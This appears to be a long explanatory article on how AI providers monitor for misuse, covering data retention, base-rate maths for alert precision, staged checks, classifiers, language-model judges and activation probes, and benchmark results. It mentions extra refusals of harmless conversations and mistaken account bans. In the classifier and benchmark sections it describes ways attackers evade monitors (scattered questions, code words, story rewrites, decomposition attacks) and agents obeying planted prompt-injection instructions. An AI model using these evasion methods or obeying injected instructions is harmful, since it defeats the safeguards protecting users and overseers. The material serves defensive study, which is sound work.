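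One argument against keeping logs is that they attract intruders, because they gather in one place what an intruder would otherwise have to collect from many systems. Courts can also demand them. Axoflow, which sells tools for managing security data, cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as proof that litigation can override a 30-day deletion rule, and argues that only data nobody stored is reliably safe from a court order. Letting a provider hold the data also creates paperwork for the companies that use it. Customers told Anthropic that adding another trusted data vendor meant notifying all their own clients and changing contracts.

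Retention also raises a question of fairness, because it exposes every customer's text to catch a few misusers. A determined misuser can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, so there is good reason to doubt that logging will stop the most capable attackers. That objection is weaker for stolen keys, because the thief uses whatever account is available, and it barely applies to manipulation, because the attacker doesn't choose the model.

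### Ways to compromise

One compromise is to keep the text but restrict who reads it. For Covered Models, Anthropic says no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for instance after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. The customer has to trust Anthropic to follow this procedure. Employers need similar limits, since a security team that can search every employee's chats can also read about their health or their job applications. Microsoft suggests agreeing in advance on what a system will capture, how long the company will keep it and who will have access.

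Keeping only flagged material exposes far fewer people than keeping everything. OpenAI reserves the right to store content from particular zero-retention customers when its classifiers mark it as a possible violation, and to let its staff read it. It may do this only after written notice and where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But if the classifiers miss a new kind of attack, the evidence is lost along with the harmless traffic, and nobody can go back to it later, the way Anthropic went back to its 133 million exchanges.

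A provider can also discard the text and keep a shorter description. Under its zero-retention contracts, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. These might show that an account triggered a classifier 40 times in a week, but not what anyone wrote. Written summaries contain more detail, and Anthropic's research tool Clio uses them to study patterns across many conversations. They are better for finding broad trends than single attacks. A summary of the manager's session might read "summarised email and sent invoices", which sounds like ordinary office work and leaves out the important details, address A and the stranger's message. A builder that wants to delete the emails early could therefore keep the recipients, sources and trust labels for longer, though even these reveal who has been writing to whom.

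Both companies now offer customer-held storage, which keeps the full text available to the customer, who has the best right to it. Anthropic's alerts also go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the culprit is an intruder or a rogue employee, but it achieves little if the customer's own management is behind the misuse. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a limited signal that it can use to decide on enforcement. Neither company's announcement includes the figure needed to judge the trade-off, which is how much misuse the private systems catch compared with ordinary retention.

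The most ambitious proposals would replace promises about access with technical guarantees. In confidential computing, a processor works on data in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. A monitor could then examine conversations while the customer verified that it was the agreed program and that no employee could read the conversations. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues for this approach and lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a customer who thinks an alert is wrong may have to hand over the text that the system was built to hide, because otherwise nobody at the provider can check.

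## How many alerts are true when misuse is rare?

Customers who dispute an alert will often be right, because misuse is so rare that false alerts can far outnumber true ones.

### The calculation

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 harmless ones. The provider's monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, so it flags 90 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 of the harmless ones. Its precision is about 0.09 per cent. An analyst who read 100 alerts a day would find a true one about every eleven days.

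Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision for any set of rates. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged. With the figures above, the share of flagged traffic that is harmful is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999), or about 0.0009.

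When most alerts are false, precision is roughly *b* × *r* / *f*. In the example, *r* / *f* is 90, so a conversation that triggers an alert is about 90 times more likely to be harmful than one chosen at random. An alert is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the probability of harm only from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,100. Each day, perfect recall would add only ten true alerts, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would remove 90,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about nine in a million.

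The base rate is the least certain of the three inputs, and it depends on what the provider counts as harmful. One in 100,000 is only an illustration. When Anthropic rechecked exchanges that its biological-weapons filters had not flagged, its newer model flagged only about one in two million. Rare harms can still matter. Microsoft points out that a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide.

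### From intrusion detection to AI

Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is.

When intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detection system can be. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of two in 100,000 records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be true. Missing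 some intrusions matters much less. If the software caught only 70 per cent of them at the stricter rate, the share of true alarms would fall from two-thirds to 58 per cent.

The argument carries over because the formula works the same way for conversations as for log records. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse because computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, and the same may well happen as agents generate longer traces. Two things have changed since 2000. A provider can now have another model read 100,000 flagged conversations, whereas Axelsson assumed one security officer with other duties. A false alarm about a conversation can also now lead to a customer losing their account.

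### Precision figures from test sets

Precision on a test set can be far higher than a deployed monitor would achieve, because researchers include many harmful cases to have something to measure. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go beyond their instructions, tested a monitor with a recall of 95.4 per cent and a false positive rate of 5.6 per cent. Its precision was about 60 per cent on a test set where 8.1 per cent of the runs were bad. The table applies the same two rates to other base rates.

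| Share of cases that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 8.1 per cent (the test set) | 60 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 per cent |

*StepShield* calls a rate of 8.1 per cent realistic. That might be true for a company trying out an unreliable agent, but it is implausibly high for a popular chatbot if "harmful" means serious misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, reports precision at an assumed rate of 8 per cent. It acknowledges that this figure is a rate of malicious user requests, used as the nearest available stand-in for the rate of bad behaviour by models.

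*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a fixed false positive rate, because neither number depends on how many harmful cases the test set contains. It allows a false positive rate of up to 10 per cent, which is fine for comparing monitors but would mean up to a million false alerts a day in a system with 10 million daily conversations.

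Better models may not solve this by themselves. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether AI judges could spot covert agendas in a model's answers, such as undisclosed product promotion. Even with the agendas made overt to give the judges a fair chance, the paper concluded that unless false positives are extremely rare, detectors either flag more cases than human auditors can handle or miss the cases that matter. Neither larger models nor models trained to reason at length solved the problem.

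### Checking the alerts again

The natural response is to run a second check on whatever the first monitor flags. If the second check has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones, which raises precision to 7.5 per cent. A third such check would leave 73 true alerts and ten false ones.

Staged checks also greatly reduce the work of human review. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, the first monitor's alerts would require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, while the second's would require eleven or twelve. The second check can be slow and expensive because it reads only 1 per cent of the traffic. Staging lowers recall, however, because each stage misses some true cases and later stages never see the conversations that the first one cleared.

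The weak point is the assumption that the two monitors err independently, so that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first has flagged it. Some harmless conversations look harmful. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs, which involve attacking systems to test them. The account is one person's and unconfirmed, but it is plausible. A second monitor would find the same talk of break-ins in those résumés. If the second check cleared only half of the false alerts, about 50,000 would remain and precision would be around 0.16 per cent.

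Research suggests that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or underlying design. A provider that checks one of its models with another may therefore get a less independent check than it thinks.

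In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The exact numbers won't transfer to misuse monitoring, because the task is different and a chain of checks isn't a vote, but models can agree on a wrong answer there too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when judges share an internally consistent error, they don't contradict each other in a way that would reveal it.

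Correlation between the checks might save a few more true alerts. Both monitors will usually flag blatantly harmful conversations, so more than 81 of the 90 true alerts might survive. That small gain doesn't make up for tens of thousands of extra false alerts. Giving the second check different evidence, such as the account's history or the recipient of the files, is more useful. In the recruiter's case, earlier conversations would probably have shown a lot of job adverts.

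Running monitors side by side increases the number of alerts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several classifiers at once, each looking for one type of harm. If any of them can raise an alert, their false alarms add up. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations would together flag nearly 1 per cent, unless they tended to flag the same conversations.

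### Where to set the threshold

Raising a monitor's alert threshold reduces false positives but lets more misuse go undetected. Pramod and colleagues base the threshold on human review capacity, choosing the one that catches the most harm within a fixed allowance of false positives. A team that can read 1,000 alerts a day gains little from a monitor that produces 100,000, unless it has a good way to pick which ones to read.

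Even a manageable number of alerts can be too many if most are false. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. The evidence is old and indirect, but a monitor with a precision of 7.5 per cent is far beyond that point. Attackers can also exploit frequent false alarms. Axelsson cites old advice, written for people guarding against burglars, that an intruder should tackle an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to it going off by mistake.

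The right threshold depends on capacity and on what happens to the person flagged. Suppose a company thinks that leaving a harmful account open is ten times as bad as banning an innocent user. It should ban only when the probability of harm is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The 7.5 per cent precision from two independent checks is too low to justify a ban, and banning everyone flagged would remove about twelve innocent users for each guilty one. The same alert could easily justify a closer look, which does the user much less harm.

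Microsoft recommends prioritizing harms by severity and choosing the response to each by its likelihood. Rare but severe problems can go to human reviewers, while frequent ones need automated handling. This supports setting a lower alert threshold for, say, biological weapons than for spam, even if most of the biological weapons alerts reviewers see are then false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in network security. Responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detection system useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. On an AI platform, waiting might mean leaving an account alone after one alert and reviewing it after several. Repeated alerts are strong evidence only if their causes differ, because the recruiter would trigger an alert with every batch of résumés. Waiting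 is also a poor choice when an agent is about to email confidential files.

### What happens to people flagged by mistake

OpenAI has tried a milder response than a ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers rerouted suspicious requests from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. OpenAI said that legitimate work might sometimes trigger this and told users how to report mistakes. It planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so a wrongly flagged programmer would get a weaker answer but could keep working.

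OpenAI's rules for newer models can affect more people at once. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews activity that passes certain thresholds. If an organisation doesn't send a separate identifier for each user, the whole organisation can lose access, so a false alarm about one employee could stop everyone's work.

A mistaken alert does the most damage when it leads to a ban. In November 2026, *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (每经网, 2026), a Chinese business news report, described a wave of complaints from ChatGPT users about closed accounts, including users on the $200-a-month plan. Some said they had received no warning and had lost access to their chat histories and work. OpenAI directed them to its appeals process but did not publish the number of bans or explain them, so the number of mistaken bans is unknown.

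Anthropic publishes more. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with the January and July editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's data as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
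|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 per cent |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 per cent |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 per cent |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and a larger share of appeals succeeded. We would expect both changes if Anthropic had lowered its thresholds, but a change in who appealed or how the company handled appeals could also explain the higher success rate. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives no reason for the rise in bans.

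The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4 per cent of the bans in that half-year and 11 per cent of the bans that people appealed. Neither percentage measures the monitors' precision, because more than 96 per cent of banned accounts never appealed and it is hard to tell how many of those bans were correct. A fraudster with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may also move to a competitor instead of appealing. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or opening an account from an unsupported country, and those bans have little to do with reading conversations. Still, tens of thousands of people lost accounts in those six months that Anthropic later decided to restore.

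### Comparing a system with its own past

A team can also look for changes in a system's behaviour instead of judging each conversation on its content. It first establishes a behavioural baseline, the normal range of the system's activity, and then sets alerts for meaningful departures from it. Microsoft suggests tracking the volume of text and retrieved documents, how often an agent calls tools, and how its scores on quality checks are distributed.

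A baseline for each user or agent is usually more informative than one for the whole company. An agent that reconciles accounts might open 400 files a day, while one that books meeting rooms opens three. If the booking agent opened 60 one day, the company-wide average would barely move, but the change would be obvious against the agent's own baseline. New agents have no history, so the team has to compare them with others that do the same job.

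This approach can catch attacks that nobody has described in advance, but it still has the base-rate problem. Imagine a company with 10,000 agents that tracks four daily measures for each and raises an alert when one is more than three standard deviations above its average. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their average.) If the measures followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce about 54 alerts a day. Real activity tends to have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, for example when the accounts agent closes the books at the end of a quarter.

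Baselines also go out of date. If a builder gives its assistant a new search tool, tool calls will rise for everyone. A new model may plan in more steps or write longer answers even if what users want hasn't changed. Changing a monitor also changes the number of flags. The team needs to mark each release in its records and build a new baseline afterwards. Releasing an update to some users first helps, because the team can compare them with those still on the old version during the same week.

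A baseline that updates itself automatically avoids some of this work, but Axelsson noted that an attacker could gradually train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. For example, an intruder who copies ten files a day this month and twenty the next may never stand out from the recent average. Keeping an older baseline for comparison makes this kind of evasion harder.

### Catching a small rise that lasts

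Daily limits are good at catching sudden jumps but slow to catch small, lasting increases. Suppose a monitor normally flags 20 conversations a day for one type of fraud, and a new group of fraudsters raises the average to 26. If flags arrive independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so a limit set three standard deviations above the average is about 33. At the new average, the count would exceed that limit on only about one day in thirteen. An analyst might dismiss that day as a fluke, because the count would probably be back under the limit the next day.

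The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses until they become hard to ignore. Each day the team updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's count − normal average − allowance)

The allowance absorbs ordinary variation and is commonly set to half the rise that the team wants to catch. Here that rise is six flags a day, so the allowance is three. The rule raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen level, here 20. In normal times, the total drops by three a day on average and keeps returning to zero. Once the average reaches 26 flags a day, the total grows by three a day and passes 20 after about seven days. The invented week below averages just over 26 flags a day.

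| Day | Flags | Flags minus 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | +7 | 12 |
| 4 | 25 | +2 | 14 |
| 5 | 22 | −1 | 13 |
| 6 | 29 | +6 | 19 |
| 7 | 27 | +4 | 23 (alarm) |

No day comes near the limit of 33. If flags were independent, CUSUM with these settings would raise a false alarm only once every few years. But real flags come in clusters, because one user can trigger several in an afternoon, so a team should test the rule on its own past data before relying on it. A lower alarm level would catch the rise sooner but produce more false alarms, the same trade-off as with a monitor's threshold.

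The rule can miss a lasting rise of two flags a day, because that is smaller than the allowance and the total would still tend to fall back to zero. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be fraud, a model update or a successful advertising campaign that brought in more customers. Dividing flags by the number of conversations corrects for growth in use, and release records can help show whether an update was responsible. After that, somebody has to read the flagged conversations, starting with those from around the day the total began to climb.

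## How does a monitor judge a single conversation or agent run?

Daily counts of flags depend on monitors that score each conversation or agent run. A monitor may be a text classifier trained for the task, a general-purpose language model that applies a written policy, or an activation probe, which reads the internal state of the model being monitored. They differ in cost, how soon they can raise an alert, and which inputs cause them to make mistakes.

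### Trained text classifiers

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples marked harmful or harmless. It estimates the probability that a text is harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes using such classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers write down which content to allow and which to forbid, have a language model produce examples of each, and train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

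This protection added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations in a sample of 5,000. At that rate, a system handling 10 million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more of them, presumably nearly all harmless.

Checking prompts and answers separately also missed some attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, such as food flavourings for chemicals, which looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. Such tricks can make the model much less competent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one trick and 49 per cent under another. But the difference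 between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Paid testers tried to break both this system and the older one. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 breaches of the older system in 695,000 attempts and two of the new one in 226,000. If the new system were no better, we would expect about four breaches in that many attempts, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The new classifier also used about 50 per cent more computing power.

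### Language models as judges

A language model can judge conversations without special training. The operator gives it a policy and a trace and asks for a few sentences of reasoning and a score, for example from 1 to 10. Software then extracts the score from the reply. The operator can cover a new kind of misuse by editing the policy, whereas a trained classifier generally needs new examples and more training.

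The drawback is how much the judge has to read. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with an equally capable model could double the cost of the service. Agents add to the cost, because a judge that follows a run as it happens has to reread the history after each step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the finished trace contains 50,000 tokens, but the judge has read 1,275,000 in total. Providers can store partly processed text to make rereading cheaper, but the judge still takes time to write its verdict, and until it finishes the operator must either delay the agent's next action or let it go ahead unchecked.

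Judges can also fail without an error message. Pramod and colleagues found that when they left "thinking" mode on, one model, Qwen3.6, used up its permitted output on reasoning before it gave a score. The software then recorded the lowest score, so a monitor that was excellent with the mode off did no better than chance.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic in which the model that has just had the conversation also judges it. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and its reason in one sentence. The model has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a few tokens and takes less compute than using a separate judge.

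When Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations, it flagged 78 per cent of those that a stronger judge flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger judge, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A disguised request that fooled Claude into answering may also fool it when it assesses the answer. Still, Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not found. The assessment comes after the response, so it is better for finding misusers than for blocking an answer.

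### Activation probes

While a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. These contain information about what the text means, and a probe uses them to estimate whether it is harmful. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the estimate for one token is:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights, one per activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

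A probe takes very little computing because the model has to produce the activations anyway. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a separate small classifier needs 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the guarded model.

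Training a probe is difficult because the labels usually apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so if every token in them counted as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alert, and concentrates the training on the passages that score highest. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks got past the resulting probe.

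Operators can choose how much delay to accept. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the request before the next token appears, but the model may have to wait for its score. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without slowing it down, but its alert may come too late to prevent a harmful answer. With an inline probe, the operator must also decide what happens if the score doesn't arrive in time. Letting the request continue gives attackers an opening, while stopping it turns a fault in the monitor into an outage.

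Simple probes can work poorly on very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests among computer code in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of them, because the harmless text pulled the average down. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest, and it missed 3 per cent. But using the highest score can also produce many false alarms, and one such design flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

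A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained to read, so a provider needs a new probe for each new model. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't use a probe, because it receives the model's text but not its activations. A probe also gives the analyst only a score, with no explanation for it.

### Passing doubtful cases to a better monitor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses staged checks to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores each exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. The threshold can be low because crossing it uses some extra computing but doesn't interrupt the user.

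Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it act on its verdicts. The probe flagged about 5.5 per cent of the traffic for further checking. The system would have refused 0.05 per cent of the traffic, or about one in every hundred exchanges the probe flagged. The table compares the system with the earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
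|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073 per cent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038 per cent |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036 per cent |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050 per cent |

The last system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier, and the evidence for this reduction is convincing. The evidence on security is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the last system over about 1,700 hours and found one serious breach, but at the previous system's rate they would have found only about two. Nobody found one trick that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the testing programme had found one that worked against the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

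Combining a probe with a text classifier also helps with mistakes that two text classifiers would share. On attackers' exchanges, the probe's scores were less similar to the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were to each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. These results come from attacks, so they are better evidence about missed misuse than about false alarms on harmless traffic.

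Google's system for Gemini uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Prompts in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors, weighted by seriousness, than using the probe or Flash alone. Combining the two in this way could outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, although the error margins were wide and often overlapped. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

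The weak point is that the language model never gets to correct the probe's confident mistakes. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them. Flash missed 21 per cent, so it might have caught some of the attacks the probe missed if it had received them. These probes also check only the prompt, so they can't detect when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

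OpenAI monitors its own agents through a longer series of steps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Flagging the right thing at the right time

Stopping an agent takes more than recognising a bad run, because a company can't recall data once an agent has sent it. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to test when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do. It contains about 6,200 traces of agents working with users and tools:

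- 1,165 traces where a user makes a series of small requests. In about half, these add up to something harmful, which is a decomposition attack.
- 582 more decomposition attacks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 copies of harmful traces, changed so that the agent refuses partway through.
- 2,828 traces with a prompt injection. The agent obeys the planted instruction in about two-thirds and ignores it in the rest.

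For each harmful trace, the researchers marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one trace, the user wants to steal employees' passwords. The agent drafts a fake email from the IT department at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the replies, logs in with a stolen password, and at message 68 emails the stolen data to the attacker, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be premature, because the agent is only searching for the company's staff portal, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late to stop the data being sent.

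Deciding where the window opens takes some judgement, since one could argue that drafting the email was already harmful. A language model marked the openings in the decomposition traces. When a different model marked 40 of the traces again, the two chose exactly the same message in 27 of them (67.5 per cent).

The benchmark also reports AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well scores separate harmful traces from harmless ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful traces score 9 and 6, and two harmless ones score 7 and 2. The harmful trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1. AUC ignores when the monitor raised the alarm, and a high value doesn't guarantee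 good results at the strict thresholds that real traffic requires.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were language models with different prompts, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows four of the 17, with the open model Gemma 4 as the judge. The shares flagged are the highest each monitor reached while flagging at most 10 per cent of harmless traces.

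| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Flagged at all | Flagged in the window | Injection: AUC | Flagged at all | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; judges the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; judges its content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Whole conversation; judges the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
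| Selected quotations; judges the agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

Judging content worked well for decomposition attacks but failed for injection, because every injection trace contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones where the agent ignored it. A monitor that looks for alarming text scores harmful and harmless traces alike as suspicious, and the content monitor's false positive rate never fell below 63 per cent. A monitor that judges actions can distinguish an agent that obeyed the instruction from one that didn't. In a closely matched comparison, changing another prompt to include the agent's messages and ask about its latest action raised the AUC on injection from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma, and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

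Ready-made classifiers also did worse on injection than on decomposition. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Neither has a category for an agent that follows planted instructions.

All the monitors timed their alarms poorly on decomposition attacks. The best monitor raised its first alarm within the correct window in only half the harmful traces, and using Qwen3.6 as the judge raised the best result only to 54 per cent. Most of the mistimed alarms came early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. The monitor that judged the whole conversation's content was often early by just one message, because it flagged the user's request before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores for the agent's messages raised its result from 17 to 41 per cent.

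An early alarm is useful if it gives a human reviewer a few messages' warning. It is a bigger problem if it stops the agent automatically, because the operator has then cut off a user who has not yet done anything clearly wrong. Injection leaves much less room for a late alarm, because its typical window is only two messages long, in which the agent announces what it will do and then does it. A judge that takes a minute to answer could easily miss that window unless the agent waits.

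With most judge models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these as false positives because no harm followed. A team looking for misusers might still want to know about them, since the user did ask for something harmful.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and no attacker was trying to evade the monitors. The researchers also picked thresholds on the same harmless traces they used to test them. When they used separate traces, Gemma's in-window results for decomposition fell by about 12 percentage points on average. At a stricter limit of 2 per cent false positives, most of the main combinations of monitor and attack had no workable threshold.

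### A probe that locates harm in long agent runs

The Oxford benchmark doesn't test probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far on how well a probe can locate harm within a run. The researchers work at the AI company Reflection AI and built the probe for its model, Beam. The probe reads the current activations and keeps a small running summary of what came before, so the same request can score differently depending on the earlier conversation.

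The probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks of agent traces, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model divided the traces into chunks and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each one. Labelling chunks instead of whole traces helped the probe locate harm much more precisely, although probes trained on whole traces were slightly better at recognising that a trace contained harm somewhere.

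The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless traces in a calibration set. On new traces, the probe flagged 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, while a text monitor using the general-purpose model Kimi K3 flagged 72.7 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, the probe flagged 65.0 per cent and the text monitor 27.7 per cent.

The probe and Kimi K3 are closer in performance than they look. At the 5 per cent setting, they caught almost the same share of harmful traces, with the probe flagging at least one chunk in 94.1 per cent and Kimi K3 in 92.6 per cent. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8 per cent against 7.2 per cent. It had been trained on labels from the same process that produced the test answers, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. On single requests outside an agent run, Kimi K3 and the two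 other language models tested did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

The test included 2,828 harmful traces. The probe first raised an alarm during the first harmful chunk in 56 per cent of them, before that chunk in 10 per cent and after it in 28 per cent. It raised no alarm in the other 6 per cent. A late alarm may still prevent the worst of a long attack, but by then the first harmful chunk is already over.

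The probe also did well against recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If an alarm by the end of the response counts as a block, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 kinds of forbidden behaviour. The attacking software had never faced the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid it.

With 64 users at once, running the probe on an extra graphics processor (GPU), in addition to the four that run the model, reduced Beam's total output by only 0.6 per cent, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the existing GPUs, output fell by 4.8 per cent, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing looks better for most operators, since few users would notice an extra tenth of a second.

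### When a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing

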